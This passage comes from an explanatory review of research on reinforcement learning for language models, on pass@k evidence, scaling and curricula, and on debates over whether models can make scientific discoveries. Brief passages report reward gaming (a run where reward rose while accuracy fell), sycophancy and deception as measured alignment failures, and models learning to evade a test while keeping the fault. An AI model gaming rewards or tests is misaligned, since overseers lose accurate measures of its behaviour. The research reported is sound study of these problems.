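The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Chen and colleagues and the team that combined two models both found that ordinary RLVR raises accuracy on a single attempt, but that its lead disappears or reverses when models get many attempts (high k). The critics of Yue and colleagues also don't claim that reinforcement learning supplies new facts. Wang and colleagues write that it may not impart new knowledge and attribute their gains to more reliable use of steps the models could already perform.

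The studies disagree about whether the base model could already reach all of a trained model's solutions, as Yue and colleagues claim. A few well-tested exceptions would refute that claim. The best exceptions in these studies come from Wang and colleagues' artificial tasks, while the evidence from mathematics and search is suggestive but thinner. Such exceptions would not refute the weaker claim that most gains from short training runs on mathematics come from making existing solutions more frequent. Du and colleagues' results on 29 problems support this weaker claim, as does the heavy overlap between the sets of solved problems.

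The remaining disagreement is over what counts as a "new" ability, and the answer depends heavily on how many attempts the untrained model gets. In the five-step example, it needs about 410 attempts on average to succeed once. It would probably fail all of the first 128, and a researcher who stopped there would say that training had created the ability. With 1,024 attempts, the untrained model would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and if it did, the same training would count as elicitation.

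For longer tasks, the choice of k hardly matters. If a task has 20 steps and the untrained model gets each one right 30% of the time, it would need about 29 billion attempts on average to complete the task. If training raised the success rate on each step to 95%, the model would complete the task 36% of the time. Training would only have made familiar steps more frequent, but no realistic amount of sampling would have produced the complete solution before. By the standard of accessible support, the ability to complete the task is therefore new, even though the model could already do each step.

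A correct answer that a model can produce through repeated sampling may be of little practical use if nobody can tell it from the wrong ones, as with legal advice, which no program can check. In such cases, making the right answer more frequent is very useful, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

### From small models to the leading ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. The largest in the comparison by Yue and colleagues had 32 billion weights, and most of the others had 1.5 to 12 billion. Many belong to the Qwen family, which responds unusually well to random rewards. The training was also limited. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps, Zhai and colleagues used 200 questions, and Chen and colleagues used a single set of mathematics problems.

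At the sizes tested, larger models do not clearly avoid this pattern. Yue and colleagues found that the base model overtook the trained one as attempts increased at 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, with 256 attempts per problem, the trained 8-billion-weight model trailed its base model by slightly more than the 4-billion-weight one did. Extending this to models many times larger is a guess. Yue and colleagues also limit their conclusion to "current" methods and leave open whether much more training would change the result.

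The leading models may well differ. A stronger base model succeeds at least occasionally on more problems, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce. Leading models also carry out long tasks with tools, where small gains in the reliability of each step multiply. On the other hand, longer training could worsen the overtraining that Chen and colleagues describe, unless developers keep supplying problems the model has not yet solved. Developers also combine distillation, supervised training and reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell from a finished model's abilities which stage produced them.

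Outside researchers cannot make the necessary comparison of the leading models before and after reinforcement learning, because the companies behind them do not release the base versions. The companies could do it by giving both versions of a model thousands of attempts at fresh problems, including tasks too long for the base model to complete by chance.

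## Will fine-tuning keep producing gains?

How much a leading model could improve with longer training depends on what the base model can already do, whether there are enough suitable problems and a way to check the answers, and how much more computing power would help.

### What the base model must already do

RLVR needs some successes to reinforce, but even regular successes are not always enough. Checking the final answer does not show which steps were right, so training may reinforce the wrong ones. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) worked out when training will find the right steps in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* In their simplified model, the network already has a set of operations and must learn which one to use at each step. Training makes it more likely to repeat the choices that preceded a correct final answer.

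The outcome depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio. For a given operation at a given step,

ratio = (chance of a correct answer if the model uses the operation) ÷ (chance if it uses a different one)

Training makes the operation more common if the ratio is above 1 and less common if it is below 1.

In one of their examples, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The checker accepts 1, 1 after either prompt but accepts 2, 2 only if the prompt was 1, so the model should always write 1s. Suppose it starts out writing 1 with probability p at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability p, because the second must also be 1. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, because the second must be 2 and the prompt must have been 1. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 2p/(1 − p), which is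 above 1 only if p is above one third.

A model that starts at p = 0.4 ends up always right, but one that starts at 0.3 ends up always writing 2s and is right half the time, even though it originally wrote 1, 1 in 9% of its attempts. For fine-tuning to settle on the right method, the base model must therefore use that method often enough to outweigh its successes with the wrong one.

If the right operation's ratio exceeds 1 by a fixed margin at every step, the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a solution twice as long takes about four times as many updates. The ratio meets this condition, for instance, when each wrong step cuts the chance of success by a fixed factor.

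Parity is much harder when only a secret subset of the bits counts. A model that wrongly includes or omits even one bit is right only half the time, so a correct choice about one bit helps only if all the other choices are correct too. With 20 bits and random initial choices, the ratio is about 1.000002, and the number of updates can grow exponentially with the number of bits. Barzilai and colleagues think such cases are unusual, since a wrong step in ordinary reasoning usually makes a wrong answer more likely.

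Their theory assumes that the model already has the operations it needs. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how much prior exposure is enough by controlling all of their models' training data. They trained networks with 100 million weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic word problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

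In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at all lengths. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skill to it. At 1%, they learned to solve even 20-operation problems there, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. Zhang and colleagues call this sparse exposure, but 1% of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million tokens, a lot of text about one kind of problem.

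They also tried a middle stage, called mid-training, in which the model continues to predict the next token but reads slightly harder problems than in pretraining. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Giving reinforcement learning most of the computation worked best for these problems, while giving it a small share worked best for single-attempt accuracy on moderately hard ones.

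### Problems of the right difficulty

Many reinforcement learning algorithms compare each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The table shows how often 16 independent attempts include both successes and failures.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with both outcomes |
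|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |

As a model improves, its training problems move down this table, so developers have to keep finding harder ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested how problem difficulty affects reinforcement learning in models pretrained on problems requiring 2 to 10 operations. On new problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy but never pass@128. Training on slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were already familiar or far too hard. Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides of the pass@k dispute, because pretraining already covers ordinary mathematics heavily.

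*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* applies a similar idea to five existing models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The researchers gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed. They chose ten problems that took more than 32 attempts and ten that the model never solved, and trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to those 20. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the whole process three times, re-sorting the problems each time.

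On three sets of competition problems, there were 538 cases in which a base model failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts. After training, the models solved the problem in 226 of these cases. The total number of failures fell only to 350, so the models must also have failed in 38 cases where they had succeeded before. Chance alone would produce roughly equal gains and losses, so most of the improvement is probably real. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

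The teacher's solutions may account for part of the gain, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning can do alone. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One model had already learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek's much larger R1, yet it solved only 15% of the MATH-500 problems on a single attempt. The test settings may have hidden some ability that the training then brought out.

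A good order of problems also cannot help if the model never solves any of them. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes trying to teach a model with 14 billion weights to fix bugs in whole software projects. Training eventually became stable, but the model did not learn, so Verma turned to distillation.

### Answers that can be checked

Even when a program can mark the answers, it may reward the wrong thing. In another of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A related problem is that models can reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues reduced this by also rewarding correct intermediate steps, and accuracy on their hardest problems rose by 4 to 5 points. They could check the steps because they had generated the problems themselves and knew every correct step, which is rarely true of real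 tasks.

For qualities such as helpfulness, developers often train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer and use its scores as the reward. Researchers can also turn a vague goal into a measurement. For example, they can test how often a model tells users what they want to hear, a habit called sycophancy, even though a program cannot check for it the way it would check a sum.

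In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic devised training methods that reduced ten measurable failures, including sycophancy and deception, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Fine-tuning may therefore improve partly because models find better training methods.

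These results depend on the quality of the measurements, since a model can learn to avoid the behaviour a test detects and still have the underlying fault. The claim in the title also covers only "well-characterized" failures, for which the agents had a score to improve. Models did much worse when Baig, Joren and Benton tested them on judging research proposals, where no such score exists.

### Returns to computing power

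Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by one graphics processor, studying how accuracy grows during reinforcement learning. They described it with a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens:

accuracy = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the computing power used so far, R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling. M is the computing power at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, which is close to an estimate for their best recipe, a model makes 80% of its possible gain by 2M, 94% by 4M and 98% by 8M. For a model with 8 billion weights, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted its accuracy at 100,000.

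The ceiling depended on how they trained.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | Raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different formula for updating the weights | Raised the ceiling substantially |
| Longer answers (from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | Slowed early progress but raised the ceiling |
| Larger batches of problems | Slowed early progress but raised the ceiling |
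| A larger model | Raised the ceiling and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of its training compute |
| Different ways of averaging and scaling the rewards | Mainly affected speed |

The first two changes mattered less in the finished recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time, the ceiling barely moved, perhaps because the remaining improvements compensated. Each ceiling also applies to only one model and one set of training problems. A run that levels off therefore shows that its recipe is nearing its limit, but it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning in general is.

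The early part of a training run may not show whether gains will flatten. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights for 200 steps and fitted two curves to the results. One approached a ceiling, while the other was log-linear, meaning that every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points. Both fitted almost perfectly. They extended training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the computing power. The results stayed closer to the log-linear curve when the model trained on mathematics alone, but flattened when it trained on mathematics and programming.

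Better pretraining can make reinforcement learning more productive, according to Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess because it was practical to repeat the whole training process many times. Their models, with 5 million to 1 billion weights, learned to predict moves from human games, then to write out possible continuations, and finally to solve puzzles by reinforcement learning.

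Models that predicted human moves better before reinforcement learning solved more puzzles after it. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share of computing power to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total computing budget grew. A language model with 1 billion weights, trained on mathematical text, showed a similar relationship between pretraining and later gains.

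Reinforcement learning mostly improved single-attempt accuracy. In the larger chess models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning, and more pretraining often raised it further. On hard puzzles, training brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. Continued gains from reinforcement learning may therefore depend on further progress in pretraining.

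### What training costs

A model that improves in one subject can get worse in another. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 and a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen3's training made it better at programming, but not at every task.

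Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting. When both models learned from a larger Qwen model's solutions, Gemma got worse in every area outside mathematics, while Qwen3 got worse in many areas but improved in some. The solutions were presumably closer to Qwen3's existing writing style than to Gemma's. Karan and colleagues likewise found that expert solutions work better when they suit the model being trained.

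Cheng and colleagues measured lost variety by collecting 16 answers to each of 240 questions and having a language model sort them by method. Qwen3 used an average of 3.24 methods per question before reinforcement learning and 2.66 afterwards. On one programming question, it went from three methods to one. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in the base model's 16, but those methods were not necessarily new to the model. A method that the base model used 2% of the time would be missing from 72% of 16-answer samples.

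Reinforcement learning seems to strengthen methods that work on the training problems and make the model favor them on similar problems. The model improves on those problems if the same methods work, and gets worse if they require different ones. On BoxNet, a task that Qwen3 rarely solved, training raised the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the rate of at least one success in 1,024 attempts (pass@1,024) from 34% to 51%. But on one year's AIME problems, pass@1 rose while pass@1,024 fell. Developers can limit such losses by training on a broader range of problems, but they first have to notice which abilities are declining.

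### Progress since 2024

These drawbacks have not stopped overall progress. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 6 points a year among models without long reasoning, but has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, published in April 2026, found a similar change in some other measures of ability.

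The trend up to June 2026 implied a best score of about 168 by mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Epoch AI reported in its November 11, 2026, newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, at the top of that range. There was no sign of a slowdown, though one high score does not establish a faster trend.

The index includes a few pairs of closely related models that help show how much post-training contributes. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7, compared with 133.1 for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. In July 2025, the thinking version of the largest Qwen3 model scored 144.8, compared with 139.0 for the non-thinking version. These gaps of about 6 or 7 points equal five or six months of progress at the recent rate.

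GPT-5 also scored 150.0, about 12 points above GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that GPT-5 took less computing power to train. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

All these comparisons mix the effects of better training and longer answers. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* attributes most recent gains to inference, the computing power a model uses each time it answers. But the two effects are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long chain of thought well. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, allowing longer answers helped only after enough training.

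Estimates of pretraining's contribution are no clearer. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests that better methods had the same effect as multiplying computing power by about 4.5 each year, but leaves unclear how much of this came from better pretraining and how much from later improvements.

### Further gains or a plateau?

Optimists can point out that larger models, longer answers and better algorithms have all raised the ceilings measured so far. The chess experiments also suggest that better pretraining makes later training more productive. Developers can train a new model on successful answers that an older one found through long reasoning, and implicit chain of thought did something similar for multiplication. AI agents are already devising some training methods, which could speed up the search for better ones. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer,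 wrote that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit in reasoning still", according to the news site Transformer.

Sceptics can reply that the rapid gains came from an expansion that started with little computing power and cannot last. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, used only 3.75% as much computing power as its pretraining. A developer could increase that amount about 27-fold before it matched pretraining. But OpenAI alone increased its reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3. If returns are log-linear, another gain of the same size would require another tenfold increase. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that reinforcement learning uses computing power very inefficiently, and notes that pretraining has grown little since GPT-4.

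Post-training is constrained by computing power and, as Epoch AI points out, by the need for many experiments and high-quality data, both of which take time. Gains that depend on longer answers also make every use of a model more expensive.

Benchmark scores up to November 2026 support the view that fine-tuning will keep producing gains in the short run, since progress continued after the early increases in reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence about the long run or about work that is hard to grade, because benchmarks mostly contain tasks with known answers.

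Comparing successive models with the same limit on answer length would show whether training still improves them when they cannot think for longer. Developers could also increase the computing power used for reinforcement learning tenfold several times, adding new problems each time. A plateau would be more likely if accuracy flattened despite harder problems and a better base model. If accuracy kept rising, testing the models on subjects left out of training and on work that only experts can judge would show how widely the gains applied.

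## Can language models make discoveries without experience of the world?

The strongest claims in 2026 about what language models cannot do concern inventing new scientific theories, where nobody knows the answer in advance. Proponents say the models lack something that more text cannot supply, such as bodily experience, membership of a scientific community or the detail people take in by sight.

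### The leap to a new theory

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made the most widely discussed of these claims in a position paper for ICML, a machine learning conference. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, starts from three forms of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. The table illustrates them with a wet lawn, an example that Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) use in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*

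| Form | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rain wets lawns, and it rained | The lawn is wet |
| Induction | On many days it rained and the lawn was wet | Rain wets lawns |
| Abduction | Rain wets lawns, and the lawn is wet | It probably rained |

Abduction can also mean inventing a new rule to explain a surprising fact. Einstein described a "jump" from experience to the axioms of a theory, the assumptions from which the rest follows. Zahavy's case study is Einstein's jump to general relativity, his theory of gravity.

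Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's account of gravity fitted nearly all the evidence. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that searched for rules to fit the data better would have found almost nothing to improve. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it starts from axioms rather than producing them.

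Einstein instead imagined physical situations. A person falling from a roof feels no gravity, and a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects fall as they do on Earth. These thought experiments led him to the equivalence principle, which holds that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. Zahavy thinks Einstein relied on remembered bodily sensation. Language models have no such sensations, so Zahavy calls them "structurally incapable" of the jump.

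Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from the physical assumptions Einstein had by 1915. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations in 1913, but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption and lost two years. Zahavy thinks AI could find that kind of mistake by trying different subsets of the assumptions. He thinks it might also detect the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and the newer theory of electromagnetic fields.

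This last concession weakens the argument about induction. If the clash was visible in published work, a system looking for faults had one to find, even though it lay between two theories and not between a theory and the data. Another clue in the literature was that experiments had shown, to about one part in a billion, that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Newton's theory did not explain why.

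Zahavy replies, fairly, that finding a fault is different from repairing it. But a model can propose many repairs and work out what each would imply. Success then depends on whether it would ever propose the right one and recognise it. This is the problem of accessible support from the dispute over reinforcement learning, and Zahavy does not estimate how rare the right proposal would be.

Some of his supporting evidence is also out of date. He writes that transformers struggle to work out the rules of arithmetic and so could hardly invent new physics, but the multiplication experiments showed that better training can overcome much of that difficulty. He accepts that ARC puzzles call for an abductive leap, because they give too few examples for statistics and no instructions to reason from, but he objects that they leave out physical sensation and manipulation. Models have since mastered most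 of these puzzles, including the games of ARC-AGI-3, in which a player has to act and watch what happens. His claim may still hold for leaps that depend on a body or that replace the basic assumptions of a science.

### Does the leap need a body?

In an August 2026 blog post, *Hot take: LLM can "jump"*, Yong Zheng-Xin argued that even if Einstein reached the equivalence principle by imagining a fall, that need not be the only way. According to *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026), he pointed to a later reconstruction by the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle called the graviton, and derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction.

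The example shows that the theory can be reached without imagining a falling person. It is less useful as evidence about invention, because Feynman knew which equations he was aiming for and his route relied on quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1915.

Balani and Panda prefer an example from 1900. Classical physics implied that a hot body should give off more and more energy at higher frequencies, without limit, so that the total would be infinite. Max Planck avoided this by assuming that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of size

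E = hν

where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant of nature. At high frequencies one unit is more than a body at ordinary temperatures can usually supply, so the runaway total disappears. Planck imagined no bodily experience. He changed an assumption because the mathematics built on the old one led somewhere unacceptable.

From this they draw a different impossibility claim, that a system can produce a truly new axiom only if it incurs a penalty for being wrong, and a larger penalty for a larger error. A transformer with fixed weights uses the same energy on a token whether the token is right or wrong. They add a theorem that the spread of its next-token probabilities depends only on the weights, the sampling temperature and the preceding text. They cite as evidence tests by Ahmed Gamal Eldin, in which a Llama model with 70 billion weights fell from 100% accuracy on familiar physics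 problems to 17% on unfamiliar ones, while its measured uncertainty barely changed.

The theorem is true but proves little. The preceding text includes the problem, so a network can be less certain when the problem looks unfamiliar. The Llama model's failure to do this is a fault in that model. The claim about energy also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. A reasoning model that checks its work and finds a contradiction uses more computation because it writes more tokens, and during reinforcement learning unsuccessful attempts change its weights.

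"Cost" also means several things in their argument: the size of a wrong prediction, the years Planck spent on failed attempts, and the professional isolation of Ludwig Boltzmann, whose statistical methods Planck borrowed. None of these is the energy used by a computation. Balani and Panda's theory is weaker than the example from 1900 on which they build it. They acknowledge that they have no measurement of Planck's own cognitive costs, and they have not yet run the experiments they propose.

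*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) makes the most careful case against Zahavy. Farmer rejects only the claim that every abductive step in science requires a reasoner with a body in continuous contact with the world. His counterexample is identity abduction, in which someone proposes that two structures from different fields are the same and states exactly which parts correspond. He counts an episode only if nobody supplied the correspondence beforehand, it has a consequence that others can check, and the checking came after the proposal.

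Farmer describes one such episode, in which a model that can read images was given a figure from work on gravitational memory, the lasting displacement that a gravitational wave leaves behind. The model proposed that the mathematics in the figure was equivalent to a method cosmologists use to map matter from slight distortions in the images of galaxies, and then verified this. The two fields share little specialised vocabulary, but researchers in both draw their central quantity as short lines whose two ends look the same, because the quantity is unchanged by half a turn. Farmer argues that a good diagram can reveal a hidden relation to a reasoner that has never handled a physical object.

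Farmer accepts that people with bodies invented those diagrams. If Zahavy meant only that scientific knowledge began with embodied people, the two would not disagree, since models already train on what those people wrote and drew. One genuine case is enough to refute the claim that models can never do this, but it doesn't show how often they can. To measure that, Farmer has proposed a benchmark, DAB-30, with blinded runs and false leads. Balani and Panda suggest that Einstein's own step may even have been of this kind, since he recognised two sorts of mass as one quantity.

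Floridi and colleagues separately argue that models do not perform abduction, which is reasoning from evidence to explanations. They say a model's explanations look like abduction because it learned from text in which people had already reasoned this way, but the model itself produces likely words without checking its hypotheses against reality. Their argument is about how models reach an answer, and it does not identify any hypothesis that a model could not produce. If a model proposed a correct new theory and experiments confirmed it, physicists would have the theory whether or not the model had used abduction.

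Zahavy thinks machines may yet be able to jump, and suggests giving them simulated worlds in which they can intervene, for instance by cutting the cable of an imaginary lift. *Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes a design based on a similar idea, in which a language model calls a video generator whenever a visual thought experiment would help. If that worked, the limit would apply only to models that use language alone.

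### Measuring one part of a jump

The argument is hard to settle while "jump" has no exact meaning. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) divide the jump into four steps, asking how a reasoner completes partial data by default, whether it can give up that default when the default breaks a rule, whether the new structure agrees with later observations, and how successive jumps build on one another. Their experiments cover the first two steps.

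One of the researchers' smallest problems involves a hidden set of objects, one of which is marked by an arrow from outside. An operation on the set never moves the marked object, and performing it twice puts every object back where it was. The simplest completion has a single object and an operation that does nothing. The researchers then add two rules, that the operation must move something and that the set has at most three objects. The only solution now has three objects, and the operation swaps the two unmarked ones. Of the 25 possible completions with up to four labelled objects, three have this structure, so a random guess succeeds 12% of the time. Larger problems chain several hidden sets together, and random guessing almost never solves them.

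Fourteen models attempted 259 such problems, with and without the added rules. Without the rules, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the expected default in 106 of 108 answers. With the rules, these three models were right in 159 of 162. They also passed all 54 control problems, in which different rules made the default correct, so they were not just avoiding the default.

The fourteen models gave the excluded default only once in 13,300 answers. But that figure counts wrong and unfinished answers as departures from the default, so it doesn't show how often they answered correctly. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, which answered without written reasoning, broke a rule in 2,385 of 2,416 answers. When Shi and colleagues raised the output limit from 12,000 to 18,000 tokens for four models, the number of correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432.

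The results refute the idea that language models always fall back on the most natural completion of what they have seen. But the results do not cover the part of the jump that Zahavy cares about most. The prompt tells the model which rules the default breaks and what form an answer must take, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself that absolute time, and later Newtonian gravity, should be abandoned. An ordinary search program also solves the smaller problems in about two seconds. Shi and colleagues say that generating the constraints and inventing the space of answers remain untested.

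### A language made by a community

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent much of his career studying physicists, thinks language models lack something social that frontier science requires. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, a September 2026 magazine article, he distinguishes work in a closed space from work at the frontier. In a closed space, the data are clean or the rules are fixed, as in chess, protein folding and mathematics. He accepts that computers can make discoveries there, including ones people never could. At the frontier, scientists first have to agree on what to look for and what counts as a result.

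His example is BACON, a program from the 1980s that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON received data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to separate the pattern from the noise.

Collins's next premise is that this kind of intelligence belongs to groups, as a language does. No individual controls how English changes, and a newcomer learns a specialised scientific language by spending time with people who use it. According to the article's introduction, scientists need to invent new language for problems that nobody foresaw, so a system outside their community can never make a genuine scientific discovery. Collins's own answer to whether machines can mimic human intelligence is a milder "Not yet."

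One example of a community's knowledge comes from gravitational-wave physics. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) draws on a 2014 study in which physicists explained why they ignored a paper from the fringe of their field. Someone who reads only published papers may have trouble seeing why specialists take one paper seriously and disregard another.

There is evidence that models are weak at this sort of judgement. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. The models did worst in fields where several schools of thought compete and theories keep changing, as Collins would expect. When models acted as judges, they agreed only weakly with the experts, which is consistent with the poor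 scores on the TASTE test of safety proposals.

But the same study suggests that training can fix part of this weakness. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, fine-tuned on the scientists' ratings, predicted those ratings up to 27% better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. So a model can learn at least some of a community's taste from its members' judgments, without taking part in their conversations. One drawback of predicting what scientists like is that they favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued likely truth over novelty.

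Evans also found that no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the hypothesis that a suspected effect does not exist. Models can surely write one on request, so a change of prompt or training might well correct this.

The premise about new language is harder to test. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for keeping track of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, but nobody else had to adopt it. Collins means something closer to a new concept that a field comes to need. A model could in principle introduce one through a paper, as an isolated scientist might, and the field would then decide whether to use it. His argument shows that acceptance is a social process, but not that the proposal has to come from a member of the group.

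### How much does a child see?

Yann LeCun, whose 2023 talk asked whether meaning requires sensory grounding, argued in November 2026 that AI trained only on text will never reach human-level intelligence. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report on a clip from an interview, summarizes his argument. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At about three bytes per token, he puts this at roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which also comes to around 100 terabytes.

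The sums are roughly right.

| Source | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes | 60 to 90 terabytes |
| Sight | 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes | about 115 terabytes |

LeCun concludes that people will never reach human-level AI by training on text alone. The fact that a language model and a four-year-old have taken in equal amounts of data can't support this by itself. If only the amount mattered, a model that had read the whole internet should be about as capable as the child.

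Raw quantity is also a poor measure of usable information. What a child sees at one moment is nearly the same as a tenth of a second earlier. Suppose visual input could be compressed a hundredfold, as video often can, and text fivefold. The child's 115 terabytes would shrink to a little over one, and the text to between 12 and 18. Repetition still has some value, since a learner finds regularities only in things that recur, but which source is larger depends on what one counts.

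Children who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data, yet they grow up with ordinary human intelligence. Intelligence therefore evidently doesn't require 100 terabytes of visual data, though it may require some experience of the world, since these children still touch, hear and move.

LeCun's argument depends mainly on a different premise, that text records only a narrow, abstract slice of what people know, so a system trained only on words lacks a sound intuition for physics, causes and space. This is plausible, because people rarely write down things everyone knows, such as that a cup stays on a table when they let go of it. Finding out how much of this knowledge a model can recover from text takes experiments, because it can't be worked out from the number of bytes.

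In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, which it could hardly have done without some working grasp of space and movement. But it failed in the other 39, the tests were in simulation, and leading models still make visual perception errors on questions that people find easy.

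The experiment does not test LeCun's claim directly, because the leading models no longer learn from text alone but also train on images and by trial and error. Even if LeCun is right about a system that only reads, that would not settle what these models can learn. The experiment is relevant to Zahavy's remedy, though. A language model that steers a simulated body and sees the results can already intervene in an artificial world, which is what he thinks a machine needs for thought experiments.

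### Proofs of famous conjectures

*We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries*, a RAND commentary from June 2025, said its author had found no example of a language model turning its training data into a new conceptual discovery. Its standard for such a discovery was the chemist August Kekulé's insight that benzene has a ring structure, which came after he dreamed of a snake eating its own tail. Within eighteen months of its publication, AI had settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

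On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each point must receive one of a fixed set of colours, and each rule links two points so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by colouring one point and following the rules from there. The conjecture covers puzzles where some rules have to fail. It says that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where almost all the rules can hold from puzzles where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. It follows that for many practical problems, even a slight improvement on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard.

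The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

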